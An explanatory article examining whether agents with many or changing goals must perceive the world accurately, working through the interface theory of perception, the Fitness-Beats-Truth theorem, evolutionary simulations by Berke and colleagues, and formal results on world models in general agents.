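# Whether agents with flexible goals must form accurate world models

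## The argument from flexible goals and the meanings of accuracy

The argument from flexible goals is the claim that an agent with many or changing purposes needs an accurate picture of its surroundings, while an agent with a single purpose may do well with a distorted one. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program. Versions of the argument appear in perceptual psychology, control theory and artificial intelligence research, and the meaning of "accurate" differs considerably among them.

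*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs fail if the water is too fresh or too salty and do best somewhere in between, so a graph of hatching against salinity is a bell curve. If equally many eggs hatch in two pools, one fresher than the ideal and one saltier, the frog doesn't need to tell them apart to lay its eggs well. A frog to which both pools looked the same would in effect perceive how good the water is for eggs, not how salty it is.

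But the frog also has to eat, and the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. When it is hungry, it may meet two pools that look equally bad for eggs, one fresh and full of larvae and the other brine, and be unable to choose between them. If its senses instead picked out only very fresh water, it could find food but couldn't tell middling water from brine when it needed to lay eggs. A frog that perceived salinity itself, even roughly, from low to high, could do both.

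### The argument step by step

Stated generally, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has many different goals.
2. One representation, formed before the agent knows its current goal, serves them all.
3. The goals together depend on enough of the world's structure.
4. So a representation that is good for all of the goals must match that structure.

A representation is either an internal state that an agent uses to choose its actions or the map that assigns such internal states to states of the world. A percept is the internal state that perception assigns to a state of the world. For the frog, it is the way a pool looks. A goal is a desired outcome. Models of perception usually replace the goal with a payoff function, a rule that gives the benefit of each state or resource under one particular goal. The frog has two payoff functions over the same pools. The one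 for eggs is the bell curve, and the one for food is high at the fresh end and low everywhere else.

People have far more than two goals. Berke and colleagues note that someone might want a tree branch as a weapon, kindling, a walking stick, a splint for a broken bone, or a mast. They add a replacement leg for a standing desk to show that people also take up goals that no earlier generation had.

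The second premise, in the model that Berke and colleagues use, is that the map from the world to percepts stays the same whatever the agent currently wants. The goal still affects behaviour, since the hungry frog and the frog ready to lay can jump in different directions even though they see the same pool in the same way. Without this condition, the frog could switch between two ways of seeing, each suited to one need and neither a good guide to salinity.

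The same condition applies to memory in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay on a classic result in control theory. A regulator is a device that steers a system towards a desired state. The essay's regulator receives a first batch of data, keeps some of it, and then receives a second batch that determines which "game" it has to play. It cannot recover the data it discarded, so to play every game as well as possible, it has to keep whatever could matter in any of them.

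The third premise depends heavily on what counts as "enough." A thousand goals that all rise and fall with the same bell curve count as one for this purpose. The essay on the regulator gives an exact condition: whenever two possible sets of data would justify different beliefs about the system, the best play must differ between them in at least one game. Other versions of the argument define "enough" differently, but in all of them the conclusion covers only the structure on which the goals depend. A feature of the world that makes no difference to any goal may be missing from the representation, or wrong.

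### What it takes for a representation to match the world

Structure here means relations between states: which pool is saltier, which two are most alike. The mathematical term for a map that respects such relations is homomorphism. A homomorphism preserves a structure, such as order, while it may merge some of the elements. If f is the map from salinities to percepts, and the percepts have an order of their own, then f preserves order when

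a ≤ b implies f(a) ≤ f(b)

for every pair of salinities a and b.

In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash give the example of a resource whose quantity runs from 0 to 100 and a perceiver that has only four colours, ordered red, yellow, green, blue. One way of perceiving uses red for the lowest quarter of the range, yellow for the next, then green and blue. Each colour covers twenty-five units, but every quantity that looks red is smaller than every quantity that looks yellow, and likewise for the other colours, so the map preserves the order of the quantities and is a homomorphism. Now suppose that quantities near 50 are the most beneficial. A second way of perceiving orders the colours by payoff, with blue for the best quantities, around the middle, green and then yellow for the next best on both sides, and red for the worst, at the two ends. Some green quantities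 then lie below all the blue ones and some lie above them, so no reordering of the colours would make this map a homomorphism.

In the debate that grew out of this work, a perceptual system is veridical if its percepts preserve the world's structure. An interface strategy groups states of the world by their payoff rather than by their structure. According to the interface theory, evolution generally favours such strategies.

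Neither side requires an accurate percept to resemble its object, so the experience of saltiness need not be like salt. The critic Jonathan Cohen took Hoffman and his co-authors to require that a true representation be identical with the thing it represents. Hoffman replied on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) that they require only a homomorphism.

The test can also be easy to pass. Berke and colleagues work with two colours and 11 resources in a fixed order. Red for resources 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11 counts as veridical, as does red for 1 and 2 and green for 3 to 11, or either pattern with the colours swapped. Red for 1 to 3, green for 4 to 9 and red again for 10 and 11 fails, because the red resources lie on both sides of the green ones. With so few percepts available, "veridical" means only that there is one boundary between the colours, which is much less than most people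 would expect from the word.

The definition also applies to the whole perceptual map rather than to a single perception. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish the question of whether the vocabulary of perception could describe the world truly at all from the question of whether perception, using that vocabulary, usually gets things right. A frog that occasionally misjudges a pool in bad light may still have a veridical perceptual system in this sense.

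### Four senses of "accurate"

The "match" in the argument's conclusion could have at least four meanings, one of which is preserving structure. A proof or measurement that establishes a match in one sense does not automatically establish it in the others.

The least demanding sense of accuracy is keeping distinctions. A representation is accurate in this sense if states that differ in the relevant respect lead to different internal states, however those internal states are arranged. Suppose the frog hears a bell at a fresh pool, a click at a middling one and a whistle at brine. It can tell the three apart, but nothing in the sounds indicates that middling water lies between the other two. Exchanging internal states one for one in this way is a relabelling, which keeps every distinction but may destroy order or distance.

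In *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, a commentary on the interface theory, the psychologist Shimon Edelman (2014) describes categorical consistency, which requires that the same thing reliably produce the same internal state. His example is recognising a familiar face despite the usual changes in its appearance. This complements keeping distinctions, which means that different things produce different internal states. An agent needs both to respond well to categories.

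Preserving structure requires more than giving different things different labels. Edelman's example is seeing two shades of yellow as more like each other than like a shade of green, as with ripe and unripe bananas. Perception must preserve this ranking of similarities, though he agrees with the interface theorists that the neural activity itself is nothing like its object. A mapping can also preserve order without preserving distances, as when salinities of 1, 2 and 100 produce evenly spaced percepts. Preserving order does not guarantee preserving distinctions either, since a frog to which every pool looks the same trivially satisfies the inequality above.

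Both of these senses concern how things stand at one moment. Predicting what follows an action concerns how they change. The standard way to describe change is a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation of this function with a bounded error. In symbols, if P(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and P̂ is the model's estimate of it, then

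|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

for some stated error ε. They set this apart explicitly from the looser use of "world model" for a representation of states alone, and their theorem, that agents able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain such a model, concerns prediction.

"World model" is often used more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term used for predictive models, video generators, learned simulators and systems that jointly predict observations and actions. Below, it means an approximation of the transition function unless stated otherwise.

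Accurate prediction and accurate structure don't require each other. A frog might sense salinity perfectly but have no idea what it will find if it jumps to the left. Conversely, an agent could have a complete table of transition probabilities with arbitrary names for the states. Shuffling the names consistently would leave the predictions just as good, although the names don't indicate which pool is saltier.

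An agent's memory can distinguish between environments without containing enough information to predict what happens in them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to work out from experience which of several environments it is in. Yamin and colleagues prove that if near-optimal behaviour in two environments leads through a state that looks the same in both, and the actions that are clearly best there do not overlap, then the agent's memory on arrival must differ between the two. For example, a delivery robot might reach a junction that looks the same in two buildings, with the lift to the left in one and to the right in the other. The robot needs to remember only one bit to choose the correct turn, and that bit does not contain the transition probabilities. To recover those from memory, Yamin and colleagues also assume a family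 of extra goals whose values amount to one-step predictions, and a memory good enough to estimate those values.

In the last sense, a world model is accurate if it captures causes. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and so what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. A full transition function contains part of this information, since it covers the effects of the agent's own actions. But Richens and colleagues point out that it does not in general fix the direction of influence between two variables that change at the same moment. Suppose that salinity and algae in a pool shift together from one day to the next. The transition function gives the probability of every combination tomorrow, and those probabilities fit both the hypothesis that salt kills algae and the hypothesis that algae alter the salinity. An agent can plan well without knowing which is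 true while the pool behaves as it always has. But if a farmer scoops out the algae, the agent needs to know which is true to predict whether the salinity will change. The corresponding theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), is therefore about agents that cope with many changes in their surroundings, rather than agents that pursue many goals in fixed surroundings.

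Edelman also counts causality among his kinds of perceptual truth, with thunder and lightning as the example, but he uses the term in a weaker sense, in which a causal relation is a cause followed closely in time by its effect. An agent could learn to expect the effect after the cause without knowing what would happen if something interfered.

### Accuracy and omission

An accurate representation, in any of these senses, can leave things out. Zhu writes that a model need only reproduce selected properties relevant to its purpose; a weather-forecasting model, for example, captures only some aspects of the atmosphere. The definition of veridical perception that Berke and colleagues adopt from the interface theorists likewise concerns a subset of the world, and nobody considers human vision inaccurate because it does not register X-rays or quarks. Even within that subset, an accurate representation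 can merge things that differ. Colour vision loses distinctions in this way, since lights with physically different spectra (metamers) can look exactly the same colour. Whether the remaining colours preserve any structure in the world is a separate question.

Leaving things out is different from distorting them, but where the line falls depends on what accuracy means. A thermometer marked only "cold", "mild" and "hot" is coarse. One with a single mark for both freezing and boiling, and another for everything in between, has a fault that a finer scale between those extremes would not fix. If accuracy means only keeping distinctions, however, both thermometers have the same kind of fault, because each merges temperatures that differ. The second looks worse only if accuracy also requires preserving order. Likewise, the percepts of the frog that sees pools by their value for eggs are merely coarse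 if accuracy means keeping distinctions, but false if it requires preserving order.

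## Why selection for one payoff need not favour truth

The case against accurate perception starts from an animal with a single need, such as a frog that only looks for somewhere to lay its eggs. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators generalise from such cases in their interface theory of perception. They argue that evolution shapes the senses to guide useful action and to hide the structure of the world.

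Hoffman and colleagues compare human perception with a computer desktop. The icon for a text file has a colour and a shape, but the file has neither, and seeing the transistors would only hinder someone editing it. They regard space-time as the desktop and physical objects as its icons. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash distinguish taking perceptions seriously from taking them literally. Anyone who ignores a stone risks injury, but that doesn't mean the stone is as it looks.

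Some animals rely on shortcuts. Dragonflies find water by looking for horizontally polarised reflections, so they sometimes lay their eggs on oil slicks and shiny tombstones, where the eggs die. Male jewel beetles look for females' glossy, dimpled, brown wing-cases, and have swarmed over discarded beer bottles of a similar shade. These cases show that a cue can serve an animal well until its surroundings change, but they do not show that human perception works the same way. Hoffman and colleagues rely on evolutionary games to support the general claim.

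### Games with a single payoff

In an evolutionary game, players follow different strategies, and those that collect more payoff leave more offspring. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, describes the usual version, in which two organisms compete for territories that hold different quantities of a resource. The first takes the territory it judges best, and the second chooses from what is left.

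Hoffman and colleagues ran many such contests with random draws. Perceivers that saw the world accurately were never fitter than equally complex perceivers tuned to payoff, and were generally less fit. They died out, and faster as complexity increased. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark also report simulations using genetic algorithms, which let strategies mutate and recombine over many generations.

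In one simulation of this kind, a robot collected drinks cans on a grid. Each square held between 0 and 10 cans, and the robot saw it as either red or green. The payoffs for 0 to 10 cans were 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. After 500 generations, the surviving robots saw squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans in one colour and all the others in the other. If every number of cans is equally common, the average payoff is 0.5 in the first group and about 6.6 in the second. A robot that saw 0 to 5 cans as red and 6 to 10 as green would have preserved the order of the quantities, but the average payoffs would have been about 4.8 for red and 3.8 for green, so colour would have been a poor guide to where to collect.

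The shape of the payoff function produces this result. If more cans had always been better, the colours that preserved order would have been the useful ones. Hoffman and colleagues accept this. They write that accurate perception escapes extinction only if payoff varies monotonically with the truth, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the true quantity increases. They think this is rare because living things have to keep their internal conditions within limits, and either too little or too much water, for example, kills them.

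### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues turned the pattern into a theorem about two ways of acting on a percept. Suppose that a percept x leaves the organism uncertain about the state of the world, with probability P(w | x) for each state w, and that f(w) is the payoff in that state. The "truth" strategy picks the most probable state and values the percept at the payoff of that state alone. The "fitness-only" strategy values the percept at its expected payoff,

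F(x) = Σ P(w | x) f(w),

where the sum runs over all the states. Each strategy then chooses the option to which it gives the highest value.

Suppose an animal can take a sure payoff of 5 or gamble on a food whose smell is compatible with three states. The states have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and payoffs 0, 10 and 10. An animal using the truth strategy settles on the most probable state, the first, so it expects a payoff of 0 from the food and takes the 5. An animal using the fitness-only strategy calculates the food's expected payoff as 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 and eats it.

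The paper's example has two signals and three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The first signal most probably comes from the food worth 4, and its expected payoff is 5. The second most probably comes from the food worth 3, but it has a one in five chance of coming from the food worth 20, which raises its expected payoff to 6.6. The truth strategy compares only the most probable foods, so it always chooses the first signal, which has the lower expected payoff.

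One strategy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well against either kind of opponent and better against at least one. In a very large population, the dominant strategy eventually takes over. If |X| is the number of possible percepts, the theorem states that, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the probability that fitness-only strictly dominates truth is at least

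(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1).

The bound is 0 for three percepts, 0.5 for five, about 0.78 for ten and about 0.98 for a hundred. It approaches 1 as the number of percepts grows.

Part of the proof is beyond dispute, because no rule that uses the same information can have a higher expected payoff than the rule that maximises it. So whenever the two strategies prefer different territories, fitness-only does better. To work out how often they differ when there are n percepts, Prakash and colleagues divide the n possible coincidences by the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of territories, which gives 2/(n − 1), and subtract the result from 1.

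This step is much weaker. It measures agreement by counting pairs, as if the payoff of the most likely state carried no information about the average payoff of the other states that the percept allows. Prakash and colleagues justify this by letting the payoff function be almost anything, including one that jumps everywhere. But if similar states have similar payoffs, the payoff of the most likely state is often a fair guide to the average, and the two strategies will agree more often. If each percept picks out exactly one state, they always agree, however many percepts there are. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of how often real animals would gain by giving up on truth.

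### What the losing strategy throws away

The truth strategy loses because it discards its own uncertainty. In the example with the sure 5, it starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then acts as though the first were 1. An animal that kept all three could estimate the state of the world just as accurately and still eat the food, as Bayesian decision theory recommends and as the fitness-only strategy does.

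Prakash and colleagues chose the most probable state because it has the best chance of being exactly right, and because models of vision often use it. They mention that other rules would select a different estimate, such as the average state. But any single estimate can lead to a bad choice when payoffs are uneven. The theorem therefore counts against acting on a best guess alone, not against having accurate beliefs.

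Both strategies also start from the same map from the world to percepts, and differ only in how they rank the percepts. The fitness-only organism needs the probability of every state given its percept, which is more information about the world than the truth strategy ends up using. The 2021 journal version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* accordingly states the result conditionally: if perception involves inference to states of the objective world, then a strategy that seeks only expected payoff does better. Hoffman's side takes this as support for rejecting the condition. On its view, perceivers make inferences within a space of representations that evolution has supplied, which need not share any structure with the world. The theorem is compatible with that view but does not establish it, since a perceiver that infers states of the world and weighs them by payoff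 never loses to the fitness-only strategy.

### Counting payoff functions

A companion argument makes no assumptions about how an organism uses its percepts. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) ask what share of all possible payoff functions are homomorphisms, meaning that they preserve a given structure in the world. Percepts tuned to such a function will preserve the structure too. Prakash and colleagues argue that selection will favour percepts that scramble the structure if the payoff function scrambles it.

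Take n states in a fixed order and m possible payoff values. Each state can have any of the m values, so there are mⁿ payoff functions. Prakash and colleagues leave out those that never reach the highest value, which leaves mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ. Of these, they count

2 × C(n + m − 2, m − 1)

that preserve order, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The factor of 2 is there because they accept functions that only fall as well as functions that only rise. With five states and five payoff values, 140 of 2,101 functions pass, or about one in 15. With ten of each, it is 97,240 out of about 6.5 billion, or one in 67,000. The share goes to zero as the number of states grows.

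Similar theorems hold for three other structures. Permutation groups describe rearrangements of objects, and cyclic groups describe repeated steps around a circle. Measurable spaces specify the events that can be given probabilities, and the theorem for them excludes some special cases. For a cycle of twelve states and twelve payoff values, only 12 of the nearly nine trillion functions from states to payoffs preserve the structure. It is less clear what the cyclic case tells us about perception, because payoffs run from worse to better rather than in a circle.

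The arithmetic is sound, but treating a share of functions as a probability in nature assumes that every payoff function is equally likely. Most of the functions counted are jagged, so one more gram of salt might turn the best pool into the worst, and the next gram might turn it back. Chemistry and physiology seldom behave like that. Prakash and colleagues reply that equal counting is the standard unbiased measure, and that anyone who prefers another must explain why the logic of natural selection requires it, which they believe nobody can do. But payoffs come from the physical world before selection acts on them, so the evidence for smoother functions can come from physiology rather than the logic of selection.

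Even a smooth payoff function can fail to preserve order. The frog's bell curve is smooth, yet it gives a fresh pool and a salty one the same value. Oxygen has a payoff function of the same general shape, since too little or too much of it kills. A smooth function does preserve some of the world's nearness, because pools of similar salinity have similar payoffs. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied distances or topologies (structures that describe nearness without measuring it). Their argument is persuasive about order under a single payoff that peaks in the middle, and that case doesn't depend on the count over all payoff functions.

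They also consider the objection that many payoff functions come close to preserving structure. They answer that such functions also come close to preserving countless structures that the world does not have, so selection does not especially favour the real one. This is a fair point about why a percept evolved, but it matters less to the percept's usefulness, because a ranking of pools that gets salinity right in 99 of 100 comparisons is useful whatever else it resembles.

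### Whether payoffs are part of the world

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen accepts that the payoff-tuned strategy wins these games but argues that it still depends on truth. In a 2019 Leiter Reports post, *Evolution does not select for veridical perception*, he says the simulations compare a strategy that accurately represents payoffs with one that accurately represents resources, in a game designed so that payoffs do not always rise with resources. By this reasoning, the robot that sees good squares as green correctly perceives where the good squares are.

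Hoffman and his co-authors answered an earlier version of this objection in 2015 by arguing that payoffs are not features of an organism-independent world, since they cease to exist if the organism does. Prakash and colleagues add in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* that perception does not represent payoffs accurately either, because a rule of thumb that takes little effort and beats the competition is good enough. Hoffman and Prakash had conceded more in *Objects of consciousness*, where they grant that perceptual icons carry genuine information about fitness, and that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality.

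Given that concession, the slogan that evolution hides the truth is too strong. The narrower claim still stands that percepts can represent payoffs accurately while misrepresenting the order of the resources that produce them.

Cohen also argued in 2015 that nobody can call a percept false without knowing what it represents. A dragonfly's percept of an oil slick is false if it means "water here", but true if it means "horizontally polarised light here". Prakash and colleagues reply that one can use an error-correcting code to detect a corrupted message without knowing what the message means. The analogy works if accuracy means preserving structure, since one can check whether a mapping preserves order without interpreting its outputs. But the analogy does not settle whether perception is false in Cohen's sense, in which a percept represents the world as being a certain way.

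Another objection comes from measurements of perception. Perceived loudness rises with the amplitude of a sound, roughly as amplitude to the power 0.67 for a tone of 3,000 hertz, so doubling the amplitude multiplies the loudness by about 1.6. Brightness, warmth and heaviness follow similar laws. *Philosophizing cannot substitute for experimentation* (Pizlo, 2015) argues that vision, using symmetry as a prior assumption, accurately recovers three-dimensional shapes from flat images on the retina.

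Hoffman and his supporters respond that physical measurements are also products of human perception and concepts. On this view, a law of loudness connects two kinds of human measurement, and neither has to match the world beyond them. This protects the interface theory, but it also means that no instrument reading could show that a percept was veridical. Proponents of the flexible-goals argument can avoid this problem by asking whether percepts preserve salinity as an instrument measures it, and leaving open what salinity ultimately is.

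### A payoff that never changes

In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva recounts the vision scientist Barton Anderson's (2015) objection that an animal whose perception is tuned to payoff may be able to tell that its salt level is off but not whether it is too high or too low, so it would not know how to correct it. Hoffman's side takes payoffs that are highest at intermediate amounts as evidence against veridical perception. Anderson concluded that such payoffs are a reason to expect veridical perception in animals that adjust their behaviour during their lives.

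Hoffman and his co-authors replied that the animal can try an action, notice whether its payoff rises or falls, and use that to decide what to do next. They also cited megapodes, birds that live independently from the day they hatch, as proof that inherited perception can maintain the body's balance without further learning. Their reply shows that an animal can regulate its salt level without perceiving it. But trial and error takes time, and a first attempt in the wrong direction may do serious harm. The megapodes show only that the ability can be inherited, and the inherited percept could equally be veridical.

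The idea of a single payoff is also a problem, because Hoffman and Singh (2012) themselves make fitness depend on the organism, its condition and the type of action as well as on the world. Eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala, do nothing for a sated one looking for a mate, and poison a person. Each game holds the organism, condition and action fixed, which leaves one payoff function. But drinking fresh water helps an animal with too much salt and harms one with too little, while eating salt does the reverse. A perceptual system that guided both choices would need to distinguish too much salt from too little, even if it were tuned only to payoff.

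Prakash and colleagues argue that the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoff function at any given moment. That is correct as a comparison of decision rules. But the fitness-only organism must rank its percepts again whenever the function changes, and it needs the probabilities of the underlying states to do so, because it cannot compute the new ranking from the old one alone.

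Dalla Riva therefore treats the theorem as the limiting case of a single task, and in simulations by Berke and colleagues, accurate perception has the advantage once one fixed perceptual system serves many payoffs. A discussion on Leiter Reports gives the example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, which gives it a head start. If it made the same error with everything it saw, food would also look closer than it was, and the animal would keep underestimating the effort needed to reach it.

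## Many payoffs and one perceptual system

David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) shaped much later research on sight, thought that accurate perception was worthwhile because it made behaviour flexible. A housefly's visual system works out a few quantities, such as how fast the scene is expanding, which the fly uses to time its landing, and where a small blob is heading, which it uses to give chase. Marr doubted that a fly has any notion of a surface. It sometimes wastes energy chasing a falling leaf or a distant elephant. Human vision recovers the shapes and positions of real surfaces, which takes more time and a bigger brain. "The payoff is more flexibility," Marr wrote. An animal that can do many things in many situations needs a description of its surroundings that can guide its choice among them.

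Hoffman and Singh, in *Computational Evolutionary Perception*, quote this remark and draw the opposite conclusion. They accept that an animal with more kinds of action has more payoff functions, and they describe two ways evolution could handle this. Each kind of action could have its own percepts, which becomes impractical as the kinds multiply, or several kinds could share one set. They expect a small number of representations, each serving a cluster of similar actions. A shared representation would be a compromise between payoffs, like a straight line fitted to scattered points, and they see "no principled reason" why such a compromise should carry more information about the world. But they leave the question open until someone builds detailed models.

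Berke and colleagues reject the argument that averaging all the payoff functions restores the case against accurate perception. Averaging would give the animal a single payoff again, but no animal ever receives the average. An apple has one value to someone who is hungry and another to someone who needs something to throw, and only one of these values counts at a time.

Suppose, for example, that one payoff falls steadily from 20 to 0 along a row of 11 resources and another rises from 0 to 20. The average of the two payoffs is 10 for every resource, so a percept tuned to that average need not distinguish between the resources. An animal that saw them all alike would choose at random and earn an average of 10 under each payoff. If it saw the first five in one colour and the other six in another, it could average 16 under the first payoff by choosing from the first five, and 15 under the second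 by choosing from the other six.

### The simulations

Berke and colleagues used the interface theorists' set-up, with 11 ordered resources and two colours, but changed the number of payoff functions. Each agent starts with a random assignment of colours to resources, one of 2,048 possibilities. This assignment doesn't change with the payoff function. In each round, the agent meets between 2 and 11 of the resources. It knows which payoff function applies, works out which colour is worth more on average under that function, and takes one resource of that colour.

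After 100 rounds, the agents reproduce in proportion to the payoff they have collected. Offspring copy their parent's colours, except that each resource has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching colour. The payoff functions are smooth curves with peaks in random places. Berke and colleagues left out functions that only rise or only fall, since even the interface theorists agree that these favour accurate perception. They tested nine different numbers of payoff functions and ran 1,000 simulations for each. Every simulation had 1,000 agents and lasted 1,500 generations.

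The most common perceptual map at the end of a run was veridical in 8% of runs with one payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. In the veridical runs with one payoff function, the payoff usually happened to be higher at one end of the row, so separating good resources from bad ones also separated low from high.

In the last of these conditions, 82% of all surviving agents split the resources as evenly as possible, into a run of five and a run of six. Another 2% had some other veridical map, and 11% had a map that would have been veridical if the resource at one end had been the other colour. These maps evolved even though about 99% of possible maps are not veridical and most mutations lead to a non-veridical map.

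If the result required hundreds of goals, it would be irrelevant to most animals. Berke and colleagues therefore ran a second set of simulations with only two payoff functions and varied the area of overlap between their curves. When the overlap was between 0.10 and 0.11, the dominant map was veridical in every run. It was veridical in 91% of runs at an overlap of 0.50 to 0.51, but in only about 10% when the curves were nearly identical. They conclude that the variety of the tasks matters as well as their number.

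The two sets of results do not fully agree. Five randomly chosen payoffs will usually include some that are very different from each other, but five payoffs gave a veridical map in only 12% of runs. One difference is that the curves in the first set were generally more sharply peaked. Another is that a single boundary can always separate two peaks but can never separate five from one another. With only two colours, the best available grouping may then be an irregular one that happens to suit a few of the peaks, and it probably takes many more payoffs for such accidents to cancel out. If so, going from two very different goals to five could make perception less veridical before further goals made it more so.

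### An example with two payoffs

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the payoffs for resources 1 to 11 are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 under one goal, and fall from 20 to 0 in steps of 2 under another. The table gives the average payoff to an agent that sees both colours on offer and chooses the better one.

| Perceptual map | Peaked payoff | Falling payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
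| 1–3 red, 4–8 green, 9–11 red | 17.6 | 10 | 13.8 |
| 1–2 red, 3–11 green | 12.2 | 19 | 15.6 |
| 1–5 red, 6–11 green | 11 | 16 | 13.5 |

The first map is an interface strategy tuned to the peaked payoff, and it does very well under it. Under the falling payoff, red and green resources are both worth 10 on average, so the agent can't use colour to choose between them. The second map, which preserves order, yields 5.4 less than the first under the peaked payoff but 9 more under the falling one.

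The third map also preserves order, but its average is slightly lower than the interface strategy's. An ordered percept therefore does not guarantee success, because the boundary also has to be in a useful place. This example illustrates the trade-off, but Berke and colleagues did not simulate it because they excluded payoffs that only fall.

### How much structure the percepts preserve

Berke and colleagues conclude that flexible goals lead people to perceive "the world as it is, after all," but their agents, with two colours and one boundary, can only tell the lower part of the range from the upper part. The researchers report that the pattern does not depend on the exact number of colours, which suggests that agents with more colours would divide the range into more runs.

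Even then, the percepts would not have to be in the right order. The agents never treat one colour as "more" or "less" than another, because they look up what each colour is worth under the current payoff. If low resources were red, middling ones blue and high ones green, swapping the three colours in any way would leave every agent's earnings unchanged. So selection in this model favours keeping neighbouring resources together, which is the same as preserving order when there are two colours, but with more colours, relabelling them could destroy the order without affecting earnings.

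The positions of the boundaries also depend on the goals. The even split into five and six did best when the peaks of the payoff functions were spread evenly over the range. In the example with two payoffs, the better boundary came after the second resource, because one goal made it valuable to pick out the lowest ones. An animal whose goals mostly concerned fresh water would probably evolve fine distinctions at the fresh end and coarse ones elsewhere. Even if its percepts kept salinities in order, they would misrepresent how far apart the salinities are.

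### The assumption of smooth payoffs

The result also depends on neighboring resources having similar payoffs, which the curves in the simulations guarantee. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that if each resource had a random payoff unrelated to its position, perceiving the position would be useless, and they would expect every possible map to be equally common. They expect the same of payoffs that jump up and down from one resource to the next. Most of the possible payoff functions that the interface theorists count are of these kinds. The two sides are therefore partly describing different sets of payoffs, and each can be right about the set it describes.

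Berke and colleagues defend the assumption by asking why an animal would perceive a physical dimension unrelated to payoff. This is a good reason to expect payoffs to vary smoothly along the dimensions that animals perceive. But it also limits the conclusion, because percepts then follow whatever dimension payoffs vary smoothly along, which need not be the one an observer has in mind.

Six pools, numbered from freshest to saltiest, might have warmth ranks of 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 and 6, where 1 is the coolest. If all of a frog's payoffs depend smoothly on warmth, a good two-colour perceptual map will give the three cool pools (1, 3 and 5) one colour and the three warm pools (2, 4 and 6) the other. The frog's percepts would then represent warmth accurately but look scrambled when checked against salinity. Adding more goals that depend on warmth would not change this, because the frog would need goals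 that depend on salinity for its percepts to track salinity.

### When perception has room to specialise

Real animals perceive more than one dimension at a time. Berke and colleagues discuss this case but do not simulate it, using the example of percepts that vary in colour (red or green) and size (big or small). If there are far more tasks than perceptual dimensions, they expect the percepts to be veridical as before. If there are more dimensions than tasks, each dimension can specialise in one task, and interface strategies can return.

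In the earlier example, suppose that colour follows the first map in the table, with resources 4 to 8 green and the rest red, while size follows the second, with resources 1 and 2 big and the rest small. The agent can use colour for the peaked payoff and size for the falling one, earning 17.6 and 19. No map with two colours can do as well on both. Yet resource 3 looks the same as resources 9, 10 and 11, since all four are red and small.

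Four ordinary colours, assigned in order to resources 1–2, 3, 4–8 and 9–11, would also earn 17.6 and 19, so the ordered and specialised maps do equally well on these two goals. The ordered map does better only when the agent takes up a third goal, for which the payoff rises steadily from 0 to 20. The agent can then use the ordered percepts to pick from resources 9 to 11, worth 18 on average. With the specialised percepts, its best option is the red and small group, which averages 14.5 because it includes resource 3 as well as resources 9 to 11.

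Whether varied goals favour accurate perception therefore depends on how many goals an animal has relative to how much its percepts can distinguish. Berke and colleagues themselves suggest that the interface theory may be right about an animal such as a dung beetle, which might have only one goal for its ball of dung. Marr had said much the same about the fly.

### Changing circumstances and a single goal

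A beetle looking for a tree to breed in has one goal, but the best choice may still depend on something it cannot smell. Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, bases a model on bark beetles, some of which combine a tree's odour with the colour of its bark. In the model, odour strength runs from 0 to 1. The best value is 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark, and the payoff falls on either side of it in a bell curve. The beetle sees the colour of the bark, and its sense of smell sorts odours into four percepts, ranked from red at the bottom to blue at the top.

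Martínez finds that a beetle with the best ordered map earns 0.66 on average by looking for the highest percept on light bark and the lowest on dark bark. An interface strategy in which blue covers the best odours of both kinds earns 0.44, and one tuned only to the light-bark curve earns about 0.40. The ordered map does better once the two peaks are more than about 0.15 apart, which is the standard deviation of each curve.

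The strategy with two blue regions doesn't suit the beetle, because the two peaks are never valuable at the same time. A blue percept may come from an ideal odour or a nearly worthless one. Knowing the colour of the bark doesn't help, because the percept has already merged the two odours, which is the same fault as in the averaging argument. The strategy would be excellent for a single payoff with two peaks, such as Hoffman and Singh's example, in which quantities of 25 and 75 are the most valuable and 50 is worth nothing.

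The gap between 0.66 and 0.40 is less convincing. Martínez's description of the interface strategies fits a beetle that seeks blue on every tree, whereas the beetle with the ordered map reverses its preferences when the bark is dark. The comparison therefore changes both the percepts and the rule for acting. Suppose a beetle tuned to light bark sees odours from 0.72 to 0.88 as blue, those from 0.60 to 0.72 and above 0.88 as green, those from 0.45 to 0.60 as yellow, and everything lower as red. This map does not preserve order, because green lies on both sides of blue. But most odours that are good on dark bark look red. If the beetle seeks blue on light bark and red on dark bark, and has three trees to choose from, it gets about 0.63 under the same payoff curves.

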